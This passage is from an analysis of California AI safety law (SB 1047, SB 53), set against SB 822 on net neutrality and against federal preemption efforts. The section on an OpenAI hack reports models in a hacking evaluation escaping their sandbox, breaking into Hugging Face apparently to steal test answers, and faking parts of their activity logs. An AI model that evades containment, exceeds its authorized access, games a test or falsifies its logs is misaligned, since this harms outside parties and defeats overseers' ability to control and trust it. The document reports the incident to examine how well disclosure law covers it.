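Even if all three premises are true, they support state action in general but not any particular bill. Much of Lofgren's letter was about SB 1047 itself. She thought the science of AI safety was too immature for the tests the bill required and that its rules would discourage companies from releasing open models. California's record on net neutrality is irrelevant to both objections, so Wiener had to answer them separately.

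### What SB 822 had that the AI bills lacked

SB 822 was based on the FCC's 2015 order, which had already survived a court challenge, so legislators knew that its core rules could work as law. Nearly all of SB 1047 was new, though it adapted its computing threshold from President Biden's executive order on AI. Wiener said that the bill wrote into law promises the companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. But a promise to test for dangerous capabilities doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. Lofgren complained that the bill relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that did not exist yet, and Wiener responded by pointing to a detailed draft. The bill's central duty also changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" while it was pending.

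Supporters of net neutrality could also cite actual incidents, such as Madison River's blocking of internet calls. The case for SB 1047 rested mostly on forecasts. Lofgren called the risks "hypothetical" and saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Wiener answered by citing experts, including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be one to three years away. These were reasonable grounds for a precautionary law, but SB 822 is not a precedent for basing a law on forecasts.

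The evidence has changed since then. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that risks once thought hypothetical are now "serious, documented concerns". Their examples are models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These cases vindicate the part of Wiener's forecast about cyberattacks and loss of control, but they do not show that AI has helped anyone make a biological weapon.

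The alliances also differed from those of 2018. The technology industry had not fought SB 822, but SB 1047 targeted the industry itself, and in 2024 Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed it. Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, gave it measured support after Wiener adopted some of the amendments the company proposed, and later endorsed SB 53. Nancy Pelosi, who had helped save SB 822, called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

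These differences probably help explain why the bills had such different outcomes. SB 822 lost its strongest provisions in committee and got them back within weeks. SB 1047 never became law, and legislators weakened SB 53 further before it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to California State Assembly staff, the late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm.

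### The OpenAI hack and the limits of a disclosure law

That last change mattered within a year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the internet. They got out through that flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported in September that around 700 AI agents took part.

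OpenAI disclosed the hack, but SB 53 had not required it to. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if this causes death or injury;
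- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third. The damage was far below the scale the second requires. The fourth is less clear. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reported that the law exempts the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. One could reasonably argue that the exception did not apply, but the state would still have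 had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Under SB 822, which does not depend on definitions of this kind, a provider that blocks a lawful website breaks the law, however little harm it does. SB 53 has no similar rule against letting a model hack another company. The Attorney General has opened an investigation into the hack and could ask whether OpenAI followed its own published framework, which must cover the risk of models evading oversight inside the company. But the state has few routine ways to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

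SB 53 is closer in form to the FCC's repeal order, which relied on disclosure in place of conduct rules, than to SB 822. The case for starting with disclosure is stronger in AI than in broadband, because regulators know much less about which AI practices are dangerous and which safeguards work. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 on this ground, as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Even so, SB 822 is an odd model to cite for SB 53, because SB 822 is a set of prohibitions and SB 53 contains few.

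SB 1047 would have been the closer parallel, and Wiener told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the hack. He may be right, since the bill would have required developers to assess a model's safety before using it and to report safety incidents. But its duty of care concerned critical harms, and a break-in at one company falls well short of mass casualties or an attack on critical infrastructure. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose predecessor sponsored the bill, said more modestly that California could have started setting up mandatory audits. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, though Khanna still wanted federal regulation.

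OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

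## Would the 2022 ruling protect SB 53 from federal override?

Under *ACA Connects*, an attempt by the FCC to override SB 53 would probably fail, because Congress has never given the FCC power over AI development. The ruling is much less useful against constitutional lawsuits, conditions on federal grants, or an act of Congress, all of which the Trump administration has pursued. In Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy and told federal agencies to act against state laws that conflicted with it (Federal Register, 2025).

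The order does not itself affect SB 53, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. As the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out, companies must keep obeying state AI laws until a court invalidates them. A leaked draft criticized SB 53 by name, but the signed version singled out only Colorado's AI law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought this change made federal action against SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain". The signed order still told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. SB 53 is a disclosure law, so federal officials could try to place it in that category.

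### The FCC's inquiry

The FCC took an interest in state AI laws before the order. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked the agency to examine whether those laws interfered with its duties under the Communications Act. Around the time Newsom signed SB 53 that September, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr told an industry conference that states might be regulating "a portion of AI services" too heavily and that the FCC might be able to step in. According to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*, he relied on section 253 of the Act, which covers state laws that keep companies from offering telecommunications service, and section 332, which covers mobile services.

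The FCC formally raised the question that month in a notice of inquiry, a request for comments that can lead to proposed rules. The agency asked whether state limits on AI were "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting the provision of wireline telecommunications services", as quoted in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Bonta and other state attorneys general replied in December that the FCC had no authority over information services like AI. They described state AI laws on subjects such as rent-setting and consumer scams, and argued that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*.

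Trump's order gave the FCC a task that bears more directly on SB 53. The agency must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. Carr told senators that the FCC would do so and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The FCC's deadline is 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list, which was due in March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the administration was behind schedule.

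### Testing an FCC order against SB 53

Suppose the FCC required AI developers to publish a short summary of their safety tests and declared that this rule overrode SB 53. Under *ACA Connects*, the FCC would first have to show that Congress had given it power to regulate AI development.

Title II would not give the FCC power to override SB 53, because a language model composes something new instead of carrying a customer's information unaltered. Section 253 concerns only telecommunications services, so the FCC would have to show that SB 53 keeps some company from offering one. Requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework does not do that. Section 332 bars states from regulating mobile service prices or market entry, but Congress imposed that ban itself. As Spiwak explains, the FCC's role there is to rule on states' requests for exceptions.

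The FCC might then claim ancillary authority, its limited power over Title I services. Harold Feld examined this possibility in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* and cited a D.C. Circuit ruling that the agency could not require copy protection in television equipment. The court held that the FCC's jurisdiction did not extend to what happens before or after a transmission. A developer trains a model and writes its safety framework before any customer uses the model, so the same limit would seem to apply.

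The last candidate is section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires the FCC to encourage the spread of broadband. In its 2018 repeal order, the FCC decided that this section gave it no regulatory power. Even if the FCC reversed its position again and a court agreed, the agency would still have to explain how an AI developer's safety reports slow the construction of broadband networks.

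The hypothetical order would therefore fail, and for a simpler reason than the Preemption Directive did. The FCC had once regulated broadband, but it has never claimed significant authority over AI development. SB 53 is therefore closer than SB 822 to the situation in *Louisiana*, which concerned telephone prices that Congress had placed outside the FCC's authority.

Feld thought the question "isn't even a close call". He also argued that AI may no longer count even as an information service, because the Act defines such a service as one offered "via telecommunications" and the courts now classify broadband as an information service. That argument is doubtful because broadband still uses telecommunications to carry data, but Feld's conclusion doesn't depend on it.

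Spiwak's agreement is more telling because he wants the federal government to override state AI laws. He heads the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, and warns that the industry faces "Death by Fifty State Cuts". Yet he considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC could preempt these laws under the present Act. He notes that the agency's 2015 attempt to override state restrictions on city-owned broadband also failed. He also argues that stretching the Act to cover AI could backfire by greatly expanding the FCC's powers, which a future administration could use to regulate the industry that Carr wants to protect.

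The best argument for the FCC starts from Judge Williams's view in *Mozilla* that a federal decision to regulate lightly deserves as much protection from the states as a decision to regulate strictly. He had some support from the Supreme Court, which wrote in 1983 that a federal decision to leave an area unregulated can have "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate". A new disclosure standard would also give the FCC a federal rule that the state law might conflict with, which it lacked in *ACA Connects*.

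But the rule would first have to be valid. Williams agreed that an agency needs authority from Congress, though he thought courts could infer that authority. He inferred it for broadband partly because the FCC could choose whether to classify broadband under Title I or Title II. The FCC has no such choice for AI development, so even his dissent offers little support for overriding SB 53.

Carr would have a better case against a narrower state law. Section 253 might well apply if a state restricted the AI that a telephone company uses to run its network so severely that the company could not offer service. The FCC's power over ordinary telephone lines is also much clearer. *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026) reported in October that the agency was moving against California rules on retiring old copper lines, after a request from AT&T. California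 could not defend those rules simply by citing broadband's classification under Title I.

### The Federal Trade Commission

*ACA Connects* is a weaker defense against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because Congress did give that agency power over deceptive business practices. Trump's order told the FTC to explain when this power preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the FTC proposed a policy statement in July under which a developer might break federal law if it changes its model's outputs to meet a state's requirements and doesn't tell consumers.

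California could still argue that SB 53 doesn't conflict with the ban on deception, because the law does not tell companies what their models must say. States also enforce their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC Act, and Ropes & Gray noted that lawyers have not traditionally thought the Act displaced state law. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law, though a company could cite it in court.

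### Lawsuits based on the Constitution

The Attorney General created an AI Litigation Task Force in a January 9, 2026 memo (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). Its sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. It may argue that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful.

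The claim that existing federal regulations override SB 53 is weak while so few federal AI rules exist. *ACA Connects* helps California here, since the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the absence of federal rules as a ban on state rules. But a state law that survives every preemption argument can still violate the First Amendment or the Equal Protection Clause, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide such claims in 2022.

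The Justice Department's first major intervention against a state AI law relied on equal protection. Colorado's 2024 law required developers of AI used in decisions such as lending and hiring to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI's six claims were mainly about free speech and equal protection, and the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act". The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, arguing that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

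Within days, all sides in the Colorado case asked the court to suspend the deadlines, and a magistrate judge halted enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). On May 14 the state repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the litigation was continuing in October. The case shows that a lawsuit can put pressure on a state without a ruling, though many Colorado politicians, including the governor, already disliked the law.

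The equal protection claim does not obviously apply to SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination. Free speech is the more serious concern, because SB 53 makes companies publish information about their own safety practices. A challenger could call this compelled speech, an argument already reflected in the Trump order's instructions to the Commerce Department. California would answer that it is asking for factual information about dangerous products, and *ACA Connects* would not help a court decide between the two arguments.

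A challenger also can't count on a quick injunction. In July 2026 xAI brought a First Amendment suit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images. In September a federal court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed. SB 53 had been in force for eight months by September, so a company that challenged it now might face the same objection about delay.

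In December 2025, Bullock knew of no company that had brought a preemption suit against any of the most prominent state AI laws, including SB 53. He took this as a sign that the task force would find few easy targets, because a company burdened by a law that federal regulations clearly preempted could already have sued. The Justice Department would also need standing, which means the state law must injure a concrete federal interest. Ropes & Gray thought courts might examine this closely, since Trump conceded in his order that no national AI standard exists yet.

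### SB 53's reach beyond California

The dormant Commerce Clause poses a further risk to SB 53 because the law reaches beyond California in a way that SB 822 does not. SB 822 covers only service to customers in California, so a provider can comply there and follow different practices in Nevada, as Verizon did.

SB 53 imposes duties on the developer, regardless of where its engineers work or its customers live. A company cannot easily train a model one way for California and another way for Texas, and its safety framework has to cover risks from its internal use of the model. Ropes & Gray suggested that states could defend AI laws by arguing that companies can change what a model offers within one state. That argument works for a law about outputs, but SB 53 mostly regulates what the company does internally.

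Even so, an effect outside the state does not by itself make a law unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although farmers raised most of those pigs elsewhere. The majority reasoned that the dormant Commerce Clause mainly bars discrimination against out-of-state businesses. SB 53 imposes the same duties on companies in every state, and several of the largest developers are based in California.

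Opponents of state AI laws therefore prefer an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which says a court may strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that state AI safety laws are unlikely to improve safety much. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgment for legislatures. The law in *Pike* required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona to help the state's growers, and the Court noted that this was not a safety law.

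Bullock's answer seems right for SB 53, whose requirements are light and resemble what the leading developers already do. It would be weaker for a law like SB 1047, which would have imposed audits and a duty of care on companies across the country. California would have had to use forecasts to justify a much heavier burden.

### Conditions on federal money

Bullock thought the funding provisions were the part of Trump's order most likely to change state behavior. The order tells the Commerce Department to withhold certain BEAD broadband money from states with laws on its "onerous" list, as far as federal law allows. States had planned to spend this money, which Bullock put at more than $21 billion, on things other than building networks. Other agencies must consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already has a disfavored AI law might have to promise not to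 enforce it while the grant lasts.

That is the same method as Condition 50, the BEAD term on net neutrality, and *ACA Connects* doesn't help California against either one. An agency that cannot override SB 53 might still persuade California to promise not to enforce it.

States could also argue that Congress set a formula for distributing BEAD money and never let the Commerce Department use the money to influence AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that required recipients of transportation grants to help enforce immigration law. The court found that the conditions exceeded the Transportation Department's authority, were arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. But the BEAD statute exempts the program from the usual law on arbitrary agency action, and it requires courts to uphold funding decisions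 unless they involve corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock thought states had "at least a decent chance" of winning.

Conditions on federal funding may influence even rich states. During the 2025 debate over a moratorium on state AI laws, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry (quoted by Bullock) predicted that California and New York could "afford to take a pass" on BEAD funds and keep enforcing their technology laws. Both states have since accepted BEAD grants despite the net neutrality condition.

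### What Congress could do

*ACA Connects* would not protect SB 53 against a valid federal statute that expressly overrode it, because the ruling's argument concerns only what an agency may do without power from Congress. Congress has twice rejected a general moratorium on state AI laws, in a Senate vote in July 2025 and again when it left one out of that year's defense bill.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more carefully designed proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. A document from Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize", according to Roll Call's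 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

SB 53 would lose its force as state law, but much of its content would become federal law. The draft uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires companies to publish safety frameworks. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The draft is stronger than SB 53 in some respects, with fines of up to $1 million per day and plans for auditing standards.

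California would lose its freedom to go further. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the bill would turn the present "floor" on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling". This is a practical concern after the OpenAI hack, because amending SB 53 to cover models still in training, as OpenAI itself has proposed, would look very much like a state law regulating development.

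The draft is still quite different from the FCC's 2018 repeal, because Obernolte and Trahan would replace the state rules with federal ones. Wiener's complaint that the federal government neither acts nor lets states act does not apply to their proposal, although it did apply to the 2025 moratorium.

A Senate draft followed in September, and House plans that emerged in November would keep stronger state laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and SB 53 remained in force.

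Wiener, now a congressman-elect, can vote on any preemption bill that reaches the House floor in the next Congress. He has said that he would accept a strong federal law in place of a state one. The June draft would apply much of SB 53 nationwide but bar California from strengthening its rules for three years.
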